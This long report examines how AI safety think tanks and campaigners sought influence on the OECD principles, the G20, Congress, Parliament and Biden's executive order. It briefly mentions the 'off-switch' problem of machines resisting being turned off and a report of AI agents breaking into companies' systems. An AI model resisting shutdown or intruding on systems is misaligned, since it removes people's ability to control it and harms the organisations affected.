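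The group also created its own forum. In September 2019 it invited people to Athens to discuss AI in legal systems. Jain Family Institute's *AI and the rule of law*, a participant's account, describes conversations about what various sets of ethical principles had in common and how to teach lawyers and judges about AI. The meeting became the annual Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. By the third, held online in December 2021, Greece's president was its patron, and the co-hosts included UNESCO, a European Parliament panel and the Council of Europe. According to GCED Clearinghouse's *Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable on AI*, more than 3,600 people from 120 countries attended the first four editions.

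The Future Society's roundtables changed subject after ChatGPT. The fifth, held in Washington in late 2023 with the OECD among the co-hosts, was about foundation models, the large models on which chatbots run. The sixth, at the OECD's headquarters in December 2024, was about how to hold AI developers accountable. A year later, 140 people met in London to discuss serious AI incidents and "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours that governments should prohibit. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) lists speakers from the UN, the European Commission, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic.

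A small organisation that can bring such people together gets to present its framing of a problem to officials and write the summary of the meeting. But the host's summary is weak evidence of what the guests believed, and even weaker evidence of what they did afterwards.

The same caution applies to the praise from OECD officials that The Future Society publishes. It is probably sincere, since the OECD has kept working with the group for years. But the group chose which remarks to publish, and officials who regularly appear in public with a partner have little reason to criticize it. Officials can also admire a report without changing anything because of it.

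### The OECD takes up advanced AI

In 2023 the OECD set up an Expert Group on AI Futures. One of its three chairs was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI and has long warned that people could lose control of advanced systems. The others were Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German labour ministry official who had also been in the 2018–19 group. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) explains that few international efforts were looking at how AI might develop.

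The group's remit went well beyond the 2019 principles and included best practices in AI safety and the possible arrival of AGI. In its 2023 description of the group, the OECD claimed "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for AGI and reduce its risks long before anyone builds it, a statement absent from the principles.

Russell's appointment gave the safety researchers a prominent voice at the OECD, but only in a group that advised a working party of government officials, which in turn answered to the committee. The group met for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, usually online, or between 10 and 13 hours a year. Its meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak freely, but it makes process tracing nearly impossible because the published summaries name no speakers.

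The group's work fed into an OECD paper on future AI risks and benefits, which White & Case's *AI Watch* dates to 14 November 2024. The paper's ten policy priorities include clearer liability rules, more safety research and measures against a race between developers, all of which safety groups had been asking for. But ChatGPT's release had by then led many governments to ask about advanced AI, and the OECD would probably have published something on the subject without Russell. He and his colleagues more plausibly affected how much of the paper dealt with loss of control.

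### What changed in the principles

The OECD's governments revised the principles on 3 May 2024. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, compared the old and new versions clause by clause. On safety and related subjects, the main differences are these:

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination" | "Human agency and oversight", plus ways to override, repair or decommission a system that may cause undue harm or behaves in undesired ways |
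| Misuse | Systems should remain safe under foreseeable misuse | Safeguards should also address unintended uses and both deliberate and accidental misuse |
| Risk management | Part of the safety principle | Part of the accountability principle, with more on cooperation between developers, suppliers and users |
| False information | No specific provision | New provisions on misinformation and the integrity of information |

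The OECD's move of risk management from its safety principle to its accountability principle makes some statistics misleading. Giardini and Fritz match 74 kinds of regulatory requirement in national rules to the OECD's principles. After the revision, the share under accountability rose by 8 points to 32 per cent, while the share under safety fell by 7 points. The shares changed because the researchers reclassified the same requirements to follow the OECD's new headings, not because governments had lost interest in safety.

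The clause on overriding and decommissioning most resembles the safety researchers' concerns. Russell has worked on the "off-switch" problem, which is how to design a machine that lets people turn it off even when that stops it from reaching its goal. His expert group was already meeting when officials prepared the revision, and it advised the working party that drafted the revision, so he could have influenced the clause.

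The evidence doesn't establish that Russell influenced the OECD's new clause. In 2021 the European Commission had already proposed that people overseeing high-risk AI should be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button, and emergency stops are far older than AI. The clause also covers ordinary malfunctions, such as a hiring program that rejects qualified women. The OECD's commentary is evidence against Russell's influence, since it presents the revised principles as a response to "tangible" risks and leaves hypothetical scenarios to the organization's foresight work. The clause may have passed because officials worried about AGI and officials worried about faulty software could both vote for it.

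By the time of the revision, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles, including the European Union.

### Thresholds, incidents and company reports

Other OECD work came closer to what safety groups wanted from regulation. In 2024 the OECD asked for public comments on risk thresholds for advanced AI, meaning levels of danger or capability at which a developer would have to add safeguards or stop. Think tanks and the leading AI companies had already written a good deal about these thresholds. The consultation gave think tanks a chance to influence the OECD's work, but it began after governments had finished revising the principles, which contain no such thresholds.

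The OECD also worked on AI incidents, cases in which an AI system causes harm. It had an expert group on the subject by 2023, and later published common definitions and, in February 2025, a paper on a common framework for reporting incidents. Governments need shared definitions to compare accidents across borders, as aviation authorities do. The Future Society made incidents a main theme of its London roundtable in December 2025, when the OECD had been working on them for at least two years, so on this subject the think tank may have been following the OECD as much as leading it.

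The G7 asked more of companies directly. In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, it began the Hiroshima Process on generative AI, and that October it issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. Companies that follow the code test their models, including for dangerous capabilities, report the models' limits and protect the models from theft. According to the OECD, a reporting framework followed in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers so that others can compare them.

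Companies face no penalty for not filing, and those that file can describe their own practices in a flattering light. Think tanks can still use the answers to hold companies to what they have said in public. It is less clear whether think tanks helped to bring the scheme about. They had called for testing and disclosure, but the G7's governments started the process when every large government wanted a response to ChatGPT, and several AI companies preferred a voluntary code to a law.

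In July 2024 the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI merged their AI work under the partnership's name. The OECD counts 44 members in the merged partnership: its own 38 countries plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Before the merger, the partnership gave outside experts more freedom to choose their projects than an OECD committee does. The merger brought these experts closer to officials who can negotiate a recommendation, but left them with one fewer independent forum.

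### A think tank forum with little to bind anyone

The G20 has a channel for think tanks called Think20, or T20. It is an engagement group, which means it is attached to the G20 but is non-governmental, and it has met since 2012. Think tanks from the country holding the G20 presidency usually run it. They divide the subjects among task forces, which collect short policy briefs from researchers around the world. The organisers summarise the main recommendations in a communiqué and present it to that country's government before the leaders' summit.

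The leaders' declaration, which is not binding on governments, comes out of a different process. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate it line by line. They may read the T20's communiqué, but they don't have to use it. They also have plenty of other advice. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts twenty-two official working groups and three task forces by South Africa's presidency in 2025.

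No published account appears to show that a T20 brief on AI influenced a leaders' declaration. A brief may have had some effect through a conversation with a sherpa, or by giving an official a useful phrase. But the clearest case of AI language reaching a G20 text is still from 2019, when it came through the OECD.

After Japan, the G20 presidency went to Saudi Arabia, Italy and then, from 2022 to 2025, four developing countries: Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa. At New Delhi in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, the leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles and promised a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI. Think tanks in the four developing countries often had different priorities from the safety groups. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from South Africa* describes speakers at the Johannesburg T20 in November 2025 objecting that a handful of countries and firms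 control computing power and advanced models, and that global AI frameworks reflect the risks that rich countries worry about. A government still building basic digital infrastructure may see warnings about superintelligence as another concern of rich countries.

The United States did not endorse the declaration that leaders adopted in Johannesburg, and it cut back the agenda when it took over the G20 presidency for 2026. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes four tracks in place of the many working groups, with AI under innovation. There was no formal T20, but six American institutes organised an informal one, according to Brookings' *Informal T20*. All six, among them Brookings, CSIS and the Stimson Center, are generalist think tanks.

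The organisers use different names for their AI workstream. Brookings calls it "Governing AI and other innovative technologies". The Stimson Center's *T20 U.S. in 2026* (2026) calls it "Boosting Innovative Technologies, including Artificial Intelligence", which is much closer to the administration's language.

Official statements that year gave safety groups little to build on. Progreso Hispano News' *Líderes del G20 priorizan IA y seguridad comercial* (2026) reports that in September, finance ministers and central bank governors described AI as a general-purpose technology and predicted that countries which speed up its responsible adoption will lead in prosperity. Even these remarks appeared only in a statement by the American chair, because one member would not agree to the text. News' *G20 foreign ministers conclude Atlanta meeting with focus on energy security* (2026), on the foreign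 ministers' October meeting, covers shipping, fertiliser, nuclear power and Ebola, but not AI safety.

The informal T20 held its own summit in New York on 18 and 19 November. A few days later, WAM's *TRENDS Global participates in T20 Summit in New York* (2026) reported that the discussions would inform a final communiqué. The Stimson Center's calendar listed one more sherpa meeting, on 11 and 12 December, two days before the leaders were due in Miami.

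## How did their methods change after ChatGPT?

Before ChatGPT, most AI safety think tanks avoided publicity. Less than four months after its release, the Future of Life Institute publicly asked the AI industry to stop training its largest models. Over the next three years, other groups hired lobbyists, commissioned polls, drafted bills and asked legislators to sign warnings about extinction. Even so, most people in the field kept doing research.

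### Three public statements

In the institute's letter of 22 March 2023, the signatories asked AI laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading company announced a pause.

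The best-documented official response to the letter came in April from twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act. They thought parts of the letter were alarmist but agreed that AI was advancing faster than politicians had expected, and they asked the American and European presidents to call a summit. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who study AI's present harms and whose work the institute had cited, objected that speculation about future machine minds distracted from the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power today.

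The Center for AI Safety asked for much less. On 30 May 2023 it published a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Because the sentence prescribed no policy, people who disagreed about regulation could all sign it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament, though this did not commit her to any action.

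In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, gives the two conditions for lifting the ban: scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign this time. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a ban, points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories included political figures who seldom agree, such as Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. No government seems to have answered the statement directly. The closest to an official reply came eleven months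 later, when British ministers declined to support a bill with the same aim.

### New groups in Washington

Several new organisations opened in Washington in 2023. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced most of them to effective altruism:

- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) began publishing research that September. Its money came from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance.
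- The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) started in August under Daniel Colson, an entrepreneur who had once organised student groups for effective altruism. Its first donors, from technology and finance, were anonymous.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was the project of Eric Gastfriend, who ran an addiction-treatment company and told Matsakis that he was paying for everything himself. It later received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

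The Center for AI Safety registered its first federal lobbyist at about the same time. AIPI said it had already met two dozen lawmakers, and it planned to start formal lobbying too. US law requires an organisation with its own lobbyists to register once its lobbying costs pass a threshold, which at the time was $14,000 a quarter. Registered organisations must regularly report what they spend and which issues they raise, so outsiders can follow their lobbying more easily than the private advice that CSET and others had relied on, although the reports don't show whether anyone in Congress changed their mind.

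Matsakis thought that these groups, despite their differences, belonged to one ideological tradition, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside it. Colson was already trying to distance himself from effective altruism, whose reputation had suffered when prosecutors charged one of its biggest donors, the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud.

### Polls and how to read them

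AIPI specialised in polling. In August 2023 it published a YouGov survey in which 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow down the development of AI and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Matsakis found that Axios, Vox and other outlets covered its early research and polls. Such figures helped make up for the safety groups' small following, because they gave nervous legislators reason to think that supporting regulation would be popular.

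An advocate who pays for a poll also chooses the questions, and answers on unfamiliar subjects depend heavily on wording. In a 1941 experiment, the pollster Donald Rugg asked some people whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy and others whether it should "forbid" them. Although not allowing the speeches means the same as forbidding them, three-quarters of those with an opinion in the first group would not allow them, while just over half in the second would forbid them.

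The effect was smaller when pollsters asked about the pause letter. YouGov found that between 58 and 61 per cent of Americans favoured a pause, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent in favour, using wording it considered more neutral.

Poll results can depend more on which policy is proposed than on how the question is phrased. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in early 2025, 87 per cent of Britons supported a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60 per cent supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. A campaigner can quote either figure as support for "regulating AI". The Future of Life Institute's survey for its 2025 statement found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, a figure that combines people who want safety tests with people who want a permanent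 ban.

More than half of respondents supported caution in all of these surveys, so question wording alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the polls can't show whether anyone will change their vote over AI, and a legislator may reasonably ignore a view that most constituents hold but few care much about.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), also founded in 2023, tried to get Congress to pass laws aimed explicitly at catastrophic risk. It wrote a model bill, a full text that a member could introduce with few changes. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to get a licence, and independent auditors would evaluate their models. It would also give the government emergency powers and set new rules on liability and the security of AI hardware. CAIP's staff knew that Congress was unlikely to pass anything so ambitious, so they also drafted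 narrower bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and developers' plans for handling dangerous models.

By its own count, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, most of them in the second. It ran eight briefings for more than 150 aides and showed members of Congress live demonstrations of what AI could do wrong. Congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills in three cases, including one change that strengthened a safety office. Several offices asked for ideas for the annual defence and spending bills, and CAIP sent fifteen. It also endorsed two candidates for Congress, one of whom, Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to AI company heads in language close to CAIP's.

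This is good evidence of access and some evidence of uptake, but it is unclear how much difference it made. A former employee says the staff don't really know, and most draft bills never become law.

CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Donors who had readily made six-figure gifts in 2024 mostly turned it down a year later. People who knew the funders blamed CAIP's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise, and two of its founding team left early amid disagreements about direction. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, put more of the blame on the funders. In his series of posts *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he argued that the funders judged applications too informally and that former academics dominated their staffs.

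Both explanations may be partly right. ARI also lobbied and was receiving large grants from Open Philanthropy, so funders had not rejected lobbying altogether. But they seem to have spent little on it. The same former employee guessed that direct advocacy received about 2.5 per cent of spending on AI safety, but said the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent.

### Three researchers for every advocate

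Green-Lowe also tried to measure the imbalance. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count people working on AI governance in the United States, and sorted them by job title. Fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisations did. He found 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

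Green-Lowe left out government employees, most professors, people working on the technical side of AI safety, and anyone whose job was recruiting or fundraising. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and his own ten colleagues, who would soon be looking for work. Counting all ten colleagues as advocates would have lowered the ratio to 3.1 to 1, and counting Epoch's staff as researchers would have raised it to 4 to 1. Those choices therefore make fairly little difference to the ratio, but he did not publish his list of names, so others cannot easily check how he classified people.

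He concluded that advocates should outnumber researchers, not the reverse. He argued that research on AI policy helps only if someone turns it into a bill and someone else persuades legislators to vote for it. Many congressional offices also lacked basic information. In December 2024, at least five were surprised to hear from CAIP that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. He wanted many researchers to become advocates and most of the others to work on specific bills.

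Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since he ran an advocacy group that needed money. *An Activist View of AI Governance* describes the first post as partly a fundraiser. His count could still be right, but he gives too little credit to research that reaches officials without passing through a lobbyist. For example, he would have counted Saif Khan's CSET papers on chips as "research", although Khan went on to work on the subject at the White House. Green-Lowe does allow for researchers who brief officials part-time. He assumes that they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as lobbyists, which adds the equivalent of only ten advocates. Those assumptions are surely too low for someone like Khan.

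His figures also show that the move to public advocacy was incomplete. Two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, nearly four in five of the people he counted were still researchers. GovAI, which he excluded because it is in Britain, had 32 full-time research posts by his reckoning. CSET, IAPS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London still mainly published research and advised officials.

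University researchers have also kept briefing politicians. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), its researchers warned MPs in July 2026 that Britain might lose access to the most advanced AI. The school says that a Commons committee's conclusions "closely echo" the researchers' work. But the committee published its report the day after the briefing, so the briefing can hardly have influenced it. The committee might have read the research earlier or reached the same view independently.

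### ControlAI's briefings

Late in 2024, ControlAI began sending unsolicited meeting requests to individual members of both houses of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Leticia García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had briefed more than 70 of them by mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks the politician to support a short public statement.

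By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had 125 British supporters. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so roughly one MP in fourteen supported it. In August, the campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, still listed "over 125" British supporters, along with more than 30 in Canada and over 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries.

Politicians who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* commit to very little. The first of its three parts says that leading scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, a reference to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023. In the second, the signatory agrees that specialised AI is beneficial but that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful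 systems. Supporters let ControlAI display their names and faces, but they don't promise to vote for any particular bill, and the statement doesn't mention a ban.

Supporters can also have different aims. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026) that success would mean both major investment in Britain's own AI capabilities and official recognition that superintelligence is a security threat. Many AI safety researchers would be uneasy about the investment.

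*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and another member of a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, compares the campaign with eight others. It concludes that the campaign was among the fastest in recent British politics, with only about three staff briefing politicians. Almost half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The authors disclose that ControlAI staff helped found their community and that ControlAI commented on a draft. Much of their data also came from ControlAI.

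Their totals for ControlAI include members of the devolved legislatures. Counting only Westminster, the comparison with three of the other campaigns looks like this:

| Campaign | Demand | Westminster supporters | Time | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 70 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
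| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Big Ask | Binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |

On these figures, ControlAI was fast, but not the fastest. The paper fairly points out that the People's Pledge had famous allies and a popular cause from the start, and that the Big Ask counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, which an MP could sign with almost no effort or political risk. When ControlAI began, hardly any British politician had heard of superintelligence. But the Big Ask also ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI's campaign has not produced a law.

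Meetings seem to have worked much better than mass emails. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten of the 125 supporters to them. ControlAI's campaign page tells visitors that lawmakers support it partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you", which is true but makes the messages sound more effective than that estimate suggests. PauseAI UK, a protest group, had more success with emails when it asked for something narrower. In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge by releasing a model without details of its safety tests, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. At least two of them, Lord Browne and Baroness Kidron, also support ControlAI, so adding up different campaigns' signatures would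 overcount interested politicians.

ControlAI has had far less contact with ministers. Official records show that between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. When more than 100 lawmakers who support ControlAI called for binding rules in December 2025, the government replied that existing rules already covered AI, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

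### From regulation to a ban

ControlAI then asked some of its supporters to go further. In March 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with ControlAI on an amendment that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected the idea of a "kill switch". On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence.

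ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence by its consequences, as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or get round the human authorities. This definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but a regulator would struggle to apply it to a system that doesn't exist yet. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs from which someone could build superintelligence. Most of its effect on companies would depend on what counted as a precursor.

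Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Fifteen former ministers signed, as did Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Signing the letter was a bigger commitment than signing the campaign statement, because the letter endorsed a specific ban. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support, and many sponsors introduce them mainly for publicity.

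Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for international agreement on four "guardrails", including human control and independent checks on developers, but not a ban. His office mentioned his conversations with AI company heads and the government's AI Security Institute, but not ControlAI. The letter's signatories got part of what they asked for, but Burnham had other reasons to act after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

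Later that autumn, Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP on ControlAI's list of supporters, secured a debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, set for 19 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first debate on the subject in the chamber.

ControlAI has also given a draft bill to US congressional offices of both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and halt work on any advanced system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Miotti welcomes their bill but says ControlAI's draft would leave other AI development alone.

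### Could campaigning backfire?

Some funders and researchers have long worried that public advocacy could turn AI safety into a partisan cause. If one party adopts it, the other may oppose it for that reason, and a group that has spent years building trust with officials could lose it at the next election. The Conservative Environment Network, a British group that recruits within a single party, illustrates the risk of relying on one party. It had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

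There were signs of this in Washington by late 2026. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders urging candidates to start talking about the issue. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original backers, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Although the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licences for new models, Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies to stop if they were "building Frankenstein", and members of both parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that summer.

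Advocates reply that AI would have become a political issue without their campaigning, and that talking to both parties may reduce the division. CAIP courted both Republican and Democratic offices, and ControlAI's British supporters come from all the main parties. The reply is persuasive about AI in general, since jobs, data centres and chatbots for children would have drawn politicians' attention anyway. It is weaker for extinction risk, which few politicians discussed before the safety groups raised it. How those groups first present it could still affect which party takes it up.

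Another worry is that they might succeed in passing a bad law. Congress rarely repeals a whole statute, and a rule written for 2026 models could miss dangerous models in 2030 or burden harmless ones. Drafters can reduce this risk by setting an expiry date or letting a regulator update the details. Under the House bill, for example, the new department's secretary would adjust the computing threshold every year. But a secretary could also raise the threshold until the law covers almost nothing.

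## Does funding experts in government give donors too much say?

Efforts to gain influence inside government continued alongside the new campaigns. In 2022 Open Philanthropy began paying for technology experts to work in Congress and federal agencies, through a new nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By the autumn of 2023 Horizon's fellows worked for several of the senators who were planning AI laws. Critics objected that a donor with money in an AI company was paying people who would help write the rules for that company. Horizon replied that it was supplying expertise Congress badly lacked.

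The donors clearly gained some say over which risks officials heard about, but it is much harder to show that they used it to help the companies they had invested in.

### How a donor's money reaches a Senate office

In a congressional fellowship, a foundation funds a nonprofit, which chooses specialists and pays them while they work for a member of Congress or a committee, usually for a year. The office gets an expert without using its staff budget. Senior aides direct the fellow's work, which can be substantial. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among the tasks.

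Federal agencies instead use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, under which Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the White House. The agency and the person's university or nonprofit negotiate who pays. The government paid Buchanan, so Open Philanthropy's money did not fund his time there. Borrowed officials must also obey the criminal law on conflicts of interest in the executive branch, which does not cover congressional aides. But that law applies to the financial interests of officials, their families and their employers, not to those of an employer's donors.

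Both *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cite the 1970 act as the legal basis for Horizon's fellows in Congress too. This seems to be a mistake, because the act's list of federal agencies includes executive departments, courts and bodies such as the Library of Congress, but not the offices of senators and representatives. Those offices take fellows under Congress's own ethics rules, so tightening the act would probably not affect Horizon's Senate fellows.

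### Horizon's fellows

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first cohort. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two of the fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning an AI licensing law, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

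Some of these placements mattered less than they appear to. Young's office said its fellow was a biosecurity specialist who had little part in AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, though the committee later hired that fellow full-time.

The same donor, Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND, which CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run since leaving the White House. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, and Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. In September he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

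Horizon kept growing, and in 2023 Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8 million, about four times the original grant. By late 2025, nine fellows had worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. Two fellows had worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the agency that administers the controls, and both received offers to stay in government. Republican senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office while it was writing letters about Nvidia's business in China. He later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office would not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill, so the case is evidence of access but offers little evidence of influence.

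### RAND and Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his main order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. Until officials set another threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, several times what outside analysts estimated for GPT-4.

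RAND's role became public that December. Politico reported that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House with Matheny, and some colleagues had given officials "substantial" written drafts, mainly for Section 4. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), its spokesman defended this as RAND's normal work of doing research and sharing it with policymakers. An AI researcher quoted by Liberty Nation disagreed, calling it an "influence operation" because RAND had been the "initial recommender for key provisions" instead of helping officials write down their own priorities.

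Matheny told a staff meeting shortly before the signing that RAND's analyses had informed a coming executive action. RAND has since told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements can be true if Alstott and his colleagues drafted the order.

Senator Ted Cruz went further in a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate panel on 19 September 2023. He cites the testimony and the order as a whole without matching one clause to another, so readers have to check the claim themselves. Even a perfect match would not show that the testimony shaped the order. The White House had announced in July that it was preparing an order, RAND was probably already advising on it by September, and Alstott may have been recommending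 measures that he knew were coming. The leading AI companies had also promised the White House in July that they would let outsiders test their models before release.

This is still better evidence than most think tanks can offer. RAND had access and probably wrote text that ended up in the order. The drafts would show how much, but they don't seem to be public. The White House might have demanded such reports without RAND, since Buchanan was already there and hardly needed persuading that powerful models deserved attention.

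President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A RAND paper had warned nine months earlier that a new president could overturn it and had advised Congress to consider something more permanent, but Congress had not passed a replacement. The federal centre for testing AI, which the Biden administration had set up soon after the order, survived under a new name. According to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026), Congress approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand it.

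### Present harms and future ones

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended the Senate forum, thought Open Philanthropy's network was drawing lawmakers towards the wrong problems. She called its preoccupation with speculative harms "almost like a caricature" of what people were experiencing. AI systems were already producing biased decisions and misinformation and weakening copyright and privacy. She expected that a Congress worried about extinction would choose policies that did little about these problems.

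Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He wanted to know how likely the predicted catastrophes were and how certain anyone could be. He also argued that Congress pays attention to technology so rarely that it may pass only one AI law before moving on. If so, a law about bioweapons could take the place of one about hiring software, even if both would be worth having.

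RAND replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. That is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about legislators. The executive order is a better answer to him. It had separate sections on civil rights, privacy, workers and consumers, so RAND's work on Section 4 did not push those subjects out. But the main duties it placed directly on AI developers were in Section 4, while most of the rest of the order told agencies to write guidance or study a problem.

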